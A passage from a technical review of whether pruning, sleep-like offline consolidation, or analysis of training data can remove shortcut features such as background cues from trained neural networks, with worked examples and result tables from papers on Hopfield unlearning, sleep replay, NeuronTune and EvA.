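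Deleting whole units requires a different posterior. Wright, Igel and Selvan (2024), in *BMRS*, keep the weights as ordinary numbers and multiply each unit's output by a random factor between 0 and 1. Training produces a posterior for each factor. The method deletes the unit if squeezing the factor's prior towards zero does not lower the evidence. The table shows results for the version that needs no tuned threshold, in per cent:

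| Network | Images | Accuracy without pruning | Parameters removed | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | MNIST digits | 97.4 | 48.9 | 97.0 |
| Plain network | Fashion-MNIST | 88.2 | 93.2 | 85.0 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST digits | 99.1 | 86.9 | 95.6 |
| LeNet-5 | Fashion-MNIST | 89.2 | 88.0 | 77.9 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
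| ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet | 53.0 | 75.0 | 50.6 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 57.7 | 94.6 |
| Vision transformer | TinyImageNet | 63.1 | 47.5 | 65.0 |

The automatic stopping point usually works well, but it lowered LeNet-5's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 11 points. Accuracy rose only for the vision transformer on TinyImageNet, and that gain may not come from pruning, because the unpruned network was trained without the random factors.

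A simpler rule deletes a unit when the mean of its factor is smaller than the factor's standard deviation. It removed more of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer at about the same accuracy. But on Fashion-MNIST it reduced the plain network's accuracy to 10.0%, no better than guessing. Wright and colleagues pruned after every pass through the training data and then trained for ten more passes, so these results do not show what the posterior can do by itself.

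Two related methods also work during training. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses the evidence to make networks easier to prune. *Pruning a neural network using Bayesian inference* (Mathew and Rowe, 2023) compares an ordinary network before and after pruning. This method needs no distribution over each weight, but it has to recompute the likelihood on the training data for each comparison.

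An ordinary network comes with values for m but not for s. Its developers could estimate s from the curvature of the loss, but they would need the training data. A hospital could therefore use the method offline only if the developers had supplied a posterior with the network.

### Shortcuts in the posterior

Even an exact posterior summarises the old data, including whatever misleading patterns they contain. If the three weights in the bird classifier each have s = 0.1 and a prior with σ = 1, the gains from deleting them are:

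| Term | Weight | Gain from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Idle unit | 0 | +2.3 |
| Shape | 2 | −198 |
| Background | 3 | −448 |

The rule removes the idle unit, keeps the other two, and would delete the shortcut last. If the background matched the bird in every training photograph, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, and the rule might delete shape as redundant. None of these experiments measured worst-group accuracy.

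A stored posterior could still be useful to someone who already knew which weight encoded the shortcut. The equations of Friston, Parr and Zeidman also give new values for the remaining weights, provided the posterior records how the weights vary together. If the shape and background weights have a correlation of −0.9, setting the background weight to zero raises the shape weight from 2 to 4.7 without any data. An approximation that treats the weights as independent would leave the shape weight at 2. The value of 4.7 is a rough estimate because zero lies 30 standard deviations from the background weight's mean.

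## Does a sleep-like phase remove what is spurious?

Friston, Parr and Zeidman's simulation of sleep uses Bayesian model reduction to compare a model with simpler versions of itself. Offline consolidation imitates sleep more literally by cutting a network off from its task, letting it run on noise or stored traces, and changing the weights according to the resulting activity. Several researchers have presented it as a way to remove things a network shouldn't have learned. The idea began with associative memories, where "spurious" has an exact meaning.

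### False memories in a Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that stores patterns and recalls a whole pattern from part of it. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and every pair of units shares a weight. To store a set of patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = sum over the stored patterns of (value of unit i) × (value of unit j)

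The weight is positive if the two units agree in most patterns and negative if they differ in most. Rules like this, in which a weight depends only on the activity of the two units it connects, are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy of the pattern and updates its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies the values of the other units by the connecting weights, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value. Because the weight between two units is the same in both directions, the updates always end in a state where no unit changes. Such a state is an attractor if the network also returns to it from similar states.

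Every stored pattern should be an attractor, but the network also has spurious attractors, which are stable states that nobody stored. Some are mixtures, in which each unit takes the value it has in the majority of three stored patterns. The table shows a network with eight units, grouped in pairs, that stores three patterns:

| State | Units 1–2 | Units 3–4 | Units 5–6 | Units 7–8 | Smallest margin |
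|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | + | + | + | − | 5 |
| Memory 2 | + | + | − | + | 5 |
| Memory 3 | + | − | + | + | 5 |
| Mixture | + | + | + | + | 1 |

A unit's margin is its total input multiplied by its current value, and the unit keeps that value as long as the margin is positive. In the mixture, unit 3 receives +2 from the first pair, +3 from unit 4 and −4 from the last four units, which leaves +1, so the mixture is only just stable.

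### Unlearning

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, proposed to remove such states by running the learning rule in reverse:

1. Set all the units to random values.
2. Let the network settle into a stable state s.
3. Change every weight by −ε × s_i × s_j, where ε is a small number.
4. Start again from new random values.

The procedure needs only the weights and noise. If the eight-unit network settles into the mixture and ε is 0.2, the subtraction lowers every margin in that state by 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. The smallest margin falls from 1 to −0.4, so the mixture is no longer stable. If unit 7 flips first, unit 8 follows, and the network ends up in memory 1.

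The smallest margin in each memory falls only from 5 to 4.4. The memories started with larger margins than the mixture, and the subtraction reduces those margins less because the memories differ from the mixture in two units.

Unlearning weakens whatever state the network settles into, whether that is a false memory or a real one. It works because a network that starts from noise tends to settle into mixtures and other spurious states. *Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* credits Hopfield and his co-workers with noticing this. But the network sometimes settles into a real memory too. In the example, four such subtractions would take memory 1 from 4.4 to −1.2 and erase it.

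The number of repetitions, or "dreams", therefore matters. *Eigenvector Dreaming* (2023) tracks the smallest margin across all stored memories, scaled by the size of the weights. In an overloaded network, this margin starts below zero, crosses zero after a certain number of dreams, peaks and then falls. Finding the peak this way requires the stored patterns, so someone with only the weights would need another way to decide when to stop.

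Unlearning greatly increases the number of random patterns a Hopfield network can store. Without it, a network with N units can store about 0.14N patterns, and beyond that limit it abruptly loses all of them. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) puts the limit with unlearning at about 0.6N. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, combined unlearning with a term that reinforces the real memories, and raised the limit to about N, the theoretical maximum for a network with symmetric weights.

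Biological synapses cannot grow without limit, so *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026) confines each weight to a fixed range. The limit prevents the sudden loss of all memories but greatly reduces capacity. Dreaming improved memorisation in this bounded network too.

### Dreaming in order to forget

The 1983 paper appeared in the same issue of *Nature* as Crick and Mitchison's *The function of dream sleep*, which proposed that the brain does something similar. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, the brain stem stimulates the forebrain more or less at random. Crick and Mitchison suggested that this excites unwanted patterns of activity, especially those that noise sets off easily, and that a reverse learning mechanism then weakens the synapses that produce them.

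*Dreams, endocannabinoids and itinerant dynamics in neural networks* argues that the problem for a brain is patterns that strong learning has imprinted too deeply, rather than spurious mixtures of patterns. If sleep removed mixtures, the paper reasons, dreams should be a series of meaningless, unconnected states, whereas unlearning the deeply imprinted patterns would produce dreams with meaningful and emotional content.

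A shortcut differs from a spurious attractor because it is part of what the network was meant to store. Suppose an associative memory stores bird photographs, with some units for the bird and others for the scenery. If 95% of the waterbirds appear on water, the memory is meant to store that pairing, and removing spurious mixtures of stored patterns makes the pairing easier to recall.

The over-imprinting account fits shortcuts better, since a shortcut can be a pattern that the network has learned too strongly. But the network would also strongly learn a core feature that appears in every example, and unlearning provides no way to distinguish that feature from a shortcut.

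### Sleep replay consolidation

A classifier does not settle into attractors, so it needs a different kind of sleep. Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues (2019), in *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Artificial Neural Networks*, introduced a method that later became known as sleep replay consolidation. It runs on an ordinary trained network with ReLU units:

1. Replace each unit with a spiking unit, which adds up its input over time, fires when the total passes a threshold, and then resets to zero. Between spikes, the total slowly decays.
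2. Rescale the weights in each layer, using the largest activation seen during training, so that activity can spread through the network.
3. Feed in random black-and-white noise. Each pixel is switched on with a frequency that matches its average brightness in the training images.
4. Whenever a unit fires, strengthen its connections from units that have just fired and weaken its connections from units that were silent. Leave the connections of silent receiving units alone.
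5. After a few hundred steps, undo the rescaling and restore the ReLU units.

The fourth step is a local rule with no labels and no measure of error. One can work out which connections it favours. Suppose the sending unit is active in a fraction p of the receiving unit's firings. The average change per firing is then

p × (strengthening step) − (1 − p) × (weakening step)

*Unsupervised Replay Strategies for Continual Learning with Limited Data* (Bazhenov, Dewasurendra and colleagues, 2024) uses an increase of 0.00075 and a decrease of 0.00019 for MNIST digits, so a connection grows when p is above 0.2 and shrinks when p is below 0.2.

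This can be applied to the bird classifier by letting its three terms feed one spiking unit, with weights of 2, 3 and 0. Suppose each sending unit fires independently in a tenth of the steps, and ignore any charge left over from earlier steps. The table gives p for two firing thresholds:

| Sending unit | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.53, strengthened | 0.10, weakened |
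| Background | 0.53, strengthened | 1.00, strengthened |
| Idle unit | 0.10, weakened | 0.10, weakened |

At the lower threshold, either shape or background can make the receiving unit fire, so both connections grow. At the higher threshold, only the background can, and the rule treats the shape unit like an idle one. Because the background has the larger weight, it is at least as likely as the shape to be active when the unit fires, whatever the threshold. In this simplified case, sleep suppresses the idle unit but cannot weaken the shortcut (background) relative to the core feature (shape).

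Besides the weights, the method uses the average brightness of each pixel and the largest activations, which are both stored statistics of the training data. For MNIST, the averages are only 784 numbers, and they do not show which pixels were bright together or which label went with them. Bazhenov and colleagues write that their method requires no additional data, but they chose its settings with a genetic algorithm that maximised accuracy on a labelled validation set.

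### Recovering forgotten tasks

Researchers developed sleep replay mainly to counter catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do an earlier one. The four researchers behind the 2019 algorithm tested a refined version in 2022. They trained networks on groups of classes in sequence and inserted a sleep phase after each group. One of their datasets was CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that also supplied the birds for Waterbirds. Accuracy in per cent was:

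| Tasks learned in sequence | Without sleep | With sleep |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five pairs of classes | 19 | 44 |
| MNIST digits, then Fashion-MNIST | 47 | 61 |
| CUB-200, first 100 species | 5 | 63.2 |
| CUB-200, last 100 species | 95 | 45.4 |

The knowledge of the first 100 species must still have been in the weights, because the noise contained no pictures of birds. But the network lost almost as much on the new species as it regained on the old ones, so its average over both groups rose only from 50% to 54.3%. For CUB-200 and CIFAR-10, sleep changed only the last few layers. The earlier layers came from networks trained on other photographs and stayed frozen.

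Sleep replay worked better than two well-known methods that protect important weights during new training, though a third method, orthogonal weight modification, did slightly better on most tasks. Sleep replay also helped networks that kept some old examples. With 100 stored MNIST images, a standard method for training such networks reached 65.5% alone and 78.1% with sleep.

A small experiment from the same work shows what happens to individual weights. The researchers trained a network without hidden layers on two images, then on two others that shared some pixels with the first pair. After the second round, the weights from the shared pixels favored the new answers so strongly that the network misclassified the old images.

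Sleep corrected this mainly by making the pixels unique to the old images count against the new answers. Most of the other weights, including those from the shared pixels, hardly changed. The misleading evidence therefore remained in the network, but the unique pixels now outweighed it. This worked because each old image had pixels of its own.

### Sleep with little training data

Sleep might also remove the noise that a network has fitted in a small training sample. Bazhenov and colleagues tested networks trained on small random subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With 3% of the images (1,800), sleep raised accuracy from 32% to 60% on MNIST and from 38% to 59% on Fashion-MNIST. When they used more than about 10% of the data, sleep lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. One more pass through the original training images largely repaired that damage.

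During sleep, a few connections grew stronger and most of the others that changed grew weaker. The researchers suggest that a network trained on a small sample learns rare features from outliers, and that sleep suppresses these features in favour of common ones. They did not test this by identifying rare features before sleep and measuring them again afterwards.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that sleep corrected the network's bias towards a few digits without removing any spurious feature. Before sleep, the MNIST network recognised only four digits reasonably well and assigned most images of the others to 0, 8 or 9. After sleep, it spread its answers more evenly over the ten digits, which can greatly improve the accuracy of a network that has barely begun to learn. Training for up to 50 passes through the data raised the starting accuracy, and sleep still improved it, so short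 training does not fully explain the gain.

The drop in performance with ample data is a problem for using sleep on a finished network. In the 2022 single-task experiments, sleep likewise helped undertrained networks but either did not help well-trained ones or made them slightly worse. The biased classifiers in the shortcut literature are well trained by this standard, with average accuracies above 90%.

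### Weakening synapses during sleep

According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, proposed by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, learning while awake strengthens synapses overall and sleep scales them back. In a version called down-selection, sleep spares the stronger or more useful synapses and weakens or removes the rest.

The result depends heavily on how sleep weakens the weights. If sleep halves every weight in the bird classifier, the score becomes 1 × shape + 1.5 × background, and all four classifications stay the same. If sleep subtracts 2 from every positive weight, the score becomes 1 × background, and the core feature, shape, is gone. Neither method removes the shortcut, because the background has the larger weight.

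In *Exploring napping paradigm for Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, Massey, Nichele and Hubin (2026) give networks "naps" that multiply the weights by a common factor in many small steps, while noise keeps the units firing and the learning rule keeps running. They scale the weights because pulling them all towards one fixed value would erase the learned differences between strong and weak synapses. On MNIST, well-tuned naps matched the accuracy of ordinary weight normalisation, which applies the whole factor at once. Accuracy was highest with short naps and little noise. Longer, noisier naps separated the digits more cleanly in the network's activity, but lowered accuracy.

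Sleep improved accuracy in a model by Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), described in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*. This spiking network imitates the cortex and the thalamus, which relays most signals from the senses. It was trained on only three examples of each class before a simulated deep sleep of 2,000 seconds. Afterwards it classified digits and photographs more accurately and used less energy, because its units fired less and its synapses were weaker overall. The improvement was greater when sleep could change the connections between the two regions as well as those within the cortex.

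These studies weaken synapses but do not delete them. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, tested actual pruning. Their networks learned the ten MNIST digits two at a time, while a memory store kept up to 1,000 training images with their labels. The researchers compared three ways of replaying these images: in an offline "night" after each pass through the training data, in small batches throughout training, and in occasional bursts. They then deleted the weakest connections and grew the same number of new ones, replacing about 5% per pass. Accuracy in per cent was:

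| Replay | No pruning | Pruning after replay | Pruning at fixed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline night | 84.1 | 87.2 | not reported |
| Continuous | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Occasional bursts | 89.9 | 84.6 | 86.6 |

Pruning after a night raised accuracy by 3.1 points, but accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so the gain is uncertain. The results are also exploratory and come from the images the researchers used to choose their settings. With continuous replay, pruning made no difference. With occasional bursts of replay, pruning lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, probably because it deleted connections the network needed for old digits before replay had strengthened them.

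A weak connection may be a useful one that has not been replayed enough. This could happen with a core feature that matters only in rare examples, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. If the sleep-like phase replays mostly typical photographs, pruning the weakest connections afterward could remove that feature.

The experiment also differs from offline pruning of a finished network because it replayed labelled training images, regrew connections to keep their number constant, and continued training after each round. Noise-prune, which its inventors also link to sleep, is closer to offline pruning because it needs only noise and removes connections permanently.

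Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that a separate offline phase may be unnecessary. On images held out from all tuning, the same network reached 91.6% with continuous replay and 89.0% with offline "nights". On a second held-out set, continuous replay led by only 0.3 points. It also used about twice as many replayed images as the night.

### Predictive forgetting

In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason for an offline phase. During learning, it is unclear which details of an experience will matter, so a brain or network has to record many of them. Later it can discard the details that do not help predict the outcome. They call this predictive forgetting.

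The argument rests on a limit for the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training examples and on new ones:

gap ≤ roughly √[(I(X; Z | Y) + C) / n]

X is the input, Z is the stored representation, Y is the outcome to be predicted, and n is the number of training examples. I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z holds about X beyond what Y provides. C measures how much the weights of the encoder, which maps X to Z, depend on the particular training set. Removing details unrelated to Y from Z lowers I(X; Z | Y) and tightens the limit. A refinement step that works on Z without using X again can't add information about X.

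To see what this means for shortcuts, suppose half the birds are waterbirds and the network can store only one yes-or-no feature of each photograph. Knowing the label perfectly is worth 1 bit of information. The features compare as follows:

| Stored feature | Agrees with the label | Bits about the label | Extra bits about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, always clear | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
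| Background | 95% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Shape, often unclear | 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 |

If the shape is always clear, predictive forgetting keeps the shape and discards the background, which is the desired result. If the photographs are poor and the shape predicts the label correctly only 90% of the time, the background predicts it better and carries less surplus detail, so predictive forgetting keeps the shortcut. If the background matched the label in every training photograph, predictive forgetting could not distinguish it from a perfectly clear shape.

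The limit also assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. A network that has discarded the bird's shape can therefore have a small generalisation gap by this definition and still fail on waterbirds on land.

Fountas and colleagues tested the theory on five sets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They froze an encoder and used one part of the training data to train a classifier on its representations. They used another part to train a small "refiner" network that changes a representation in repeated steps. Each round of refinement removed information about the image while increasing information about the label. Accuracy improved, and the generalisation gap shrank. On MNIST, stronger regularisation during ordinary training, such as more dropout, also narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy.

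A second experiment varied the size of the stored representations. The network decoded each one into an image, a kind of dream, and then encoded that image again under stronger pressure to keep activations small. For CIFAR-10, this made little difference when the representations had fewer than 64 dimensions, because representations that small have no room for surplus detail. At 256 dimensions and above, a classifier trained on the re-encoded representations was more accurate than one trained on the originals.

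In another experiment, a refiner rewrote the cache where Llama-3-8B stores its record of the text so far. On school mathematics problems, the gap between training and test perplexity stayed small, whereas it grew with ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these experiments pruned weights. The refiner is an additional network that changes representations, and it learned from labels or other task outcomes what to discard. Fountas and colleagues suggest that the brain achieves the same result during sleep by pruning synapses that carry unhelpful details, but this is an interpretation of their theory, not a result of their simulations.

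### Forgetting, noise and shortcuts

Most of these experiments measured how well a network recalled stored patterns or earlier tasks. Others measured its accuracy on new images from the same source, or after training on few examples. None gave a network a known shortcut and then tested it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so there is no direct evidence on whether sleep reduces reliance on shortcuts.

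Krishnan and colleagues tested their network on blurred and noisy digits, unlike the images it was trained on. Sleep raised its accuracy from about 20% to 50%. They had deliberately undertrained the network so that it would do badly on these images, and they note that the same network can handle them without sleep if it has enough training data.

Robustness to noise is also a poor test for shortcuts, because a shortcut can be more robust than the core feature. If a network averages a signal over pixels, independent noise disturbs an average over 800 background pixels half as much as an average over a bird's 200 pixels. Blurring would also damage the outline of a beak before it changed the colour of the sea. A bird classifier could therefore handle noisy photographs better by relying more on the background.

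In the closest test, Bazhenov and colleagues used a tenth of MNIST and made one digit rare by removing up to 90% of its images. The network performed poorly on that digit before sleep, and its accuracy on the digit generally rose afterwards, except when the rare digit was 8. Like worst-group accuracy, this measures performance on the examples the network handles worst.

But a rare digit has its own label, so the network can improve on it by predicting that label more often. Waterbirds on land share their label with the far more numerous waterbirds on water. If the network predicted "waterbird" more often, it would classify more of the waterbirds on land correctly, but it would also misclassify more landbirds on water, the other group that the shortcut misleads. To improve on both groups, the network has to give the bird more weight relative to the background, and the sleep rule has no access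 to the labels that would distinguish bird features from background features.

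## Can the original training data reveal which features are shortcuts?

The original training data alone can't show which of two predictive features is the shortcut. The data have labels, unlike the noise that drives sleep replay, and usually include a few photographs in which the bird doesn't match the scenery, but a developer also has to assume something about how shortcuts differ from core features. A method built on such an assumption fails where the assumption is false.

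### Two features that could trade places

Suppose the bird's shape and the background each agree with the label in 95% of the training photographs, and their errors are independent. The photographs then divide as follows:

| | Background agrees | Background disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees | 90.25% | 4.75% |
| Shape disagrees | 4.75% | 0.25% |

Swapping the words "shape" and "background" leaves the table unchanged. A procedure that works from these data therefore gets the same input whether the shape or the background is the core feature. It must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more photographs would only make the estimates of the four percentages more precise.

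In real photographs, a shortcut and a valid feature look different, and a procedure can easily tell them apart, but the data don't show which one will keep working in other settings. Examining the trained network doesn't solve this problem, because training computes the weights from the same data. The weights also depend on the network's architecture and initial weights, which may make one feature easier to learn, but a feature that is easy to learn is not necessarily valid.

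The argument doesn't depend on the features being equally reliable. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe a dataset in which feature A agrees with the label 75% of the time and feature B 85% of the time. The data come in equal parts from two environments, meaning sources between which a shortcut's relation to the label can change. Two different histories fit:

| | A in environment 1 | A in environment 2 | B in environment 1 | B in environment 2 |
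|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is the core feature | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| B is the core feature | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

If each example is tagged with its environment, the core feature is the one that agrees with the label at the same rate in every environment. Once the examples are pooled without their tags, both histories produce identical data, so choosing the feature that agrees with the label more often would pick B either way.

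Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution of inputs and labels, another process generates exactly the same distribution but has different core features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

They also tested the example on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one version the label followed the digit's shape, and in the other it followed the colour. In the test images, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy in per cent was:

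| Method | Environment tags | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Learning from failure gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. Environment inference uses a biased network to guess the missing environment tags. Invariant risk minimisation is given the tags and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It worked in both versions, while the other three methods, which had no tags, each worked in one version and failed in the other.

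### Environments and other records

The bird table shows why guessing the tags fails. Suppose we put the photographs whose shape agrees with the label in one group and the rest in another. The shape is then right 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, while the background is right 95% of the time in both, so the background looks like the stable core feature. Grouping the photographs by whether the background agrees with the label makes the shape look like the core feature instead. Lin and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the grouping may depend on the label or treat each example individually, as environment inference does.

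Their own method groups the examples by some additional record, such as the time or place of a photograph. This record must add no information about the label once the core features are known, and for every shortcut there must be some grouping in which the shortcut's relation to the label changes from group to group.

One experiment tested this on CelebA portraits, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut. The records were existing annotations such as youth and eyeglasses, and did not include gender. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training, and also with one annotation. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with the true groups reached 75.0%. Developers who stored the date and scanner of every X-ray may therefore be able to find a shortcut they could not find from the images and diagnoses alone.

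Tags are not always enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the shortcut features differ between environments by a number γ. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the core features. In one setting they analyse, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

1 / (number of environments × γ²)

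so doubling γ saves as much data as quadrupling the number of environments. A few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data identify the core feature, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. An exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that succeeded with the same number would also solve the problem of recovering a hidden sparse pattern, which they assume is hard. Because this is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption, it does not show that ordinary image data are this difficult.

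### Simplicity bias

Most methods that don't use tags assume that the shortcut is the feature a network learns more easily. This assumption is based on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features first and keep relying on them, even when a more complex feature predicts the label just as well. For example, recognising a patch of blue takes less computation than recognising a duck from any angle.

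He, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations*, trained a network on handwritten digits in which every 0 was red and every 1 was green, so shape and colour predicted the label equally well. On test images with mixed colours, the network's answers matched the colour 92.1% of the time and the digit only 56.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In theoretical work, researchers often represent an easy feature as one with little noise. Zheng and colleagues, whose *NeuronTune* supplied the formula for worst-group accuracy, analyse a linear network in this way. Let p be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and let N_core and N_short be the noise variances of the two features. Training gives the shortcut the weight

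z = (2p − 1) × N_core / (N_core + N_short)

and the core feature the weight 1 − z. When the shortcut is misleading, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and the average output is proportional to (1 − z) − z = 1 − 2z. A negative value means the wrong answer. For p = 0.95:

| Noise | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Output when the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature nine times as noisy | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.62 (wrong) |
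| Shortcut nine times as noisy | 0.09 | 0.91 | +0.82 (right) |

The shortcut agrees with the label equally often in both rows, but only the network in the first row fails when they disagree. So if a network is biased, its shortcut was probably easy to learn, which is why the assumption works as often as it does.

Shortcuts can also be complex. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses digits with a simple spurious colour and a faint watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermark indicates which of two rules links the colour to the digit. Colour alone is right as often as the more common rule applies, while colour and watermark together always give the label without reading the digit. A method that looks for the simplest feature could remove the colour's direct effect and miss this combination.

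### NeuronTune and the network's mistakes

NeuronTune assumes that a unit is affected by a shortcut if it is more active when the network is wrong than when it is right. For each unit and each class, the score is

δ = median activation on misclassified examples of the class − median activation on correctly classified examples of the class

The method flags a unit if δ is positive for any class. The three-term bird classifier misclassifies landbirds on water, where the background has the value +1, and correctly classifies those on land, where it is −1. The background's δ for landbirds is therefore 1 − (−1) = +2, so the method flags it, even though its δ for waterbirds is −2. The shape has the same value for every bird of a class, so its δ is 0 and the method keeps it.

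Zheng and colleagues' method requires no bias labels. They set the flagged units to zero and retrain the last layer on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class. They repeat both steps and keep the version with the largest sum of absolute scores, which they found to be a good guide to robustness.

The flagged units have to be deleted completely. On CelebA, setting them to zero gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Multiplying their activations by 0.2 gave 71.5%, slightly less than the 73.0% from leaving them alone. Retraining can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the outgoing weight five times as large, but it can't restore an activation that is fixed at zero by changing that weight.

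The theory behind the score applies to a network with two linear layers, under these conditions:

- The shortcut agrees with the label in more than three-quarters of the training examples.
- The core feature is much noisier than the shortcut.
- The network seldom makes a mistake when the shortcut agrees with the label.

The first two push z above one half, so the network gets a typical example with a misleading shortcut wrong. With the third, most of the examples the network gets wrong contain a misleading shortcut and most of those it gets right contain a helpful one, and the difference between the medians reflects this.

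To prove that retraining then brings the network closer to an unbiased one, Zheng and colleagues also assume that every unit responds about equally to the core feature and the shortcut. Even under this assumption, retraining leaves the weight on the shortcut unchanged and raises the weight on the core feature until the two are about equal. In the first row of the table above, the core feature's weight would rise from 0.19 to 0.81, so a typical example with a misleading shortcut would move from a wrong answer to a tie. The theorem guarantees that the network will rely less on the shortcut relative to the core feature, but not that it will stop using the shortcut.

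### Training data and held-out data

The experiments show how much depends on where the mistakes come from. Besides the three familiar benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The network has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut for contradiction. In every case they retrained the last layer on the original training data. Worst-group accuracy in per cent was:

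| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Retraining without deletion | Units identified on training data | Units identified on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 82.7 | 78.0 | 92.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 53.9 | 58.5 | 83.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 82.4 |

When the method used the training data to identify units, it helped somewhat on CelebA but did worse on Waterbirds than retraining with balanced classes and no deletion. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 26 points compared with the untouched network, though results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 10.5 points). Nearly all of the gain on CivilComments came from balancing the classes.

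Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to memorisation. A network that has memorised its training pictures of waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues' network had, classifies them correctly, so a score based on its mistakes leaves them out. The few remaining mistakes may have other causes.

Held-out data helped partly because its backgrounds can be unrelated to the labels. The Waterbirds held-out set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, and 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water. Choosing a set balanced this way adds new information about the shortcut, even if no image has a bias label.

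CelebA is different because its held-out set has nearly the same imbalance as its training set, with men making up 6.0% of the blond people in the held-out set and 5.7% in the training set. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 58.5% to 83.1%, so here the gain probably came from using pictures the network had not memorised. Developers could get the same benefit by setting aside some of their data before training, but someone who receives only the finished network and the data it was trained on cannot.

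*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) warns that a shortcut may stay hidden if the held-out set shares the correlation. Average accuracy stays high on such a set, but the CelebA result suggests that individual mistakes can still expose the shortcut. The paper's method also uses held-out examples without bias labels. It splits a frozen network's activations into concepts, uses gradients to find the suspicious ones, and suppresses them, which substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

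NeuronTune has an advantage when no bias labels are available for choosing settings. Zheng and colleagues compared it with Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice reached 81.1% on CelebA. When they chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs only ordinary class labels, its accuracy fell to 52.3%, while NeuronTune reached 83.0%.

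Mistakes can also have nothing to do with shortcuts. *Decompose and Compose* (2024) argues, against methods of this kind, that a network often has a high loss on an example because the core feature is complex. Suppose 60% of the landbirds that a network misclassifies are standing on land but look like ducks, and the other 40% are ordinary landbirds on water. A unit that detects a duck's shape then has a high median activation on the mistakes and a low one on the correct answers, so NeuronTune would delete it even though shape is the core feature. A unit that detects water, the shortcut, would stay because its median is low in both groups, as most of the landbirds in each group are on land.

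### EvA and confident answers

He and colleagues' method, Erasing with Activations (EvA), has a variant called EvA-E that doesn't need any mistakes. It assumes that shortcuts are responsible for the network's most confident answers. It starts from the energy of an example,

E = −log(sum over all classes of e^(score of the class))

which is low when the network gives some class a high score. The evidence energy of a unit for class k is the average, over the training examples of that class, of

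−(probability the network gives to k) × (weight from the unit to k) × (activation of the unit)

This value is again activation times gradient, but uses the gradient of the energy instead of the loss. The units that raise the network's confidence most have the most negative values, and EvA-E deletes their connections first. It does this separately for each class, then retrains the last layer's remaining weights on the original training data.

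In the bird classifier, the score is that of the waterbird class, with the landbird score fixed at 0. If 95% of the training waterbirds are on water, the evidence energies for waterbirds are −2.79 for the background, −1.91 for the shape and 0 for the idle unit. Deleting a third of the connections removes the background. Deleting two thirds also removes the shape, leaving only the idle unit.

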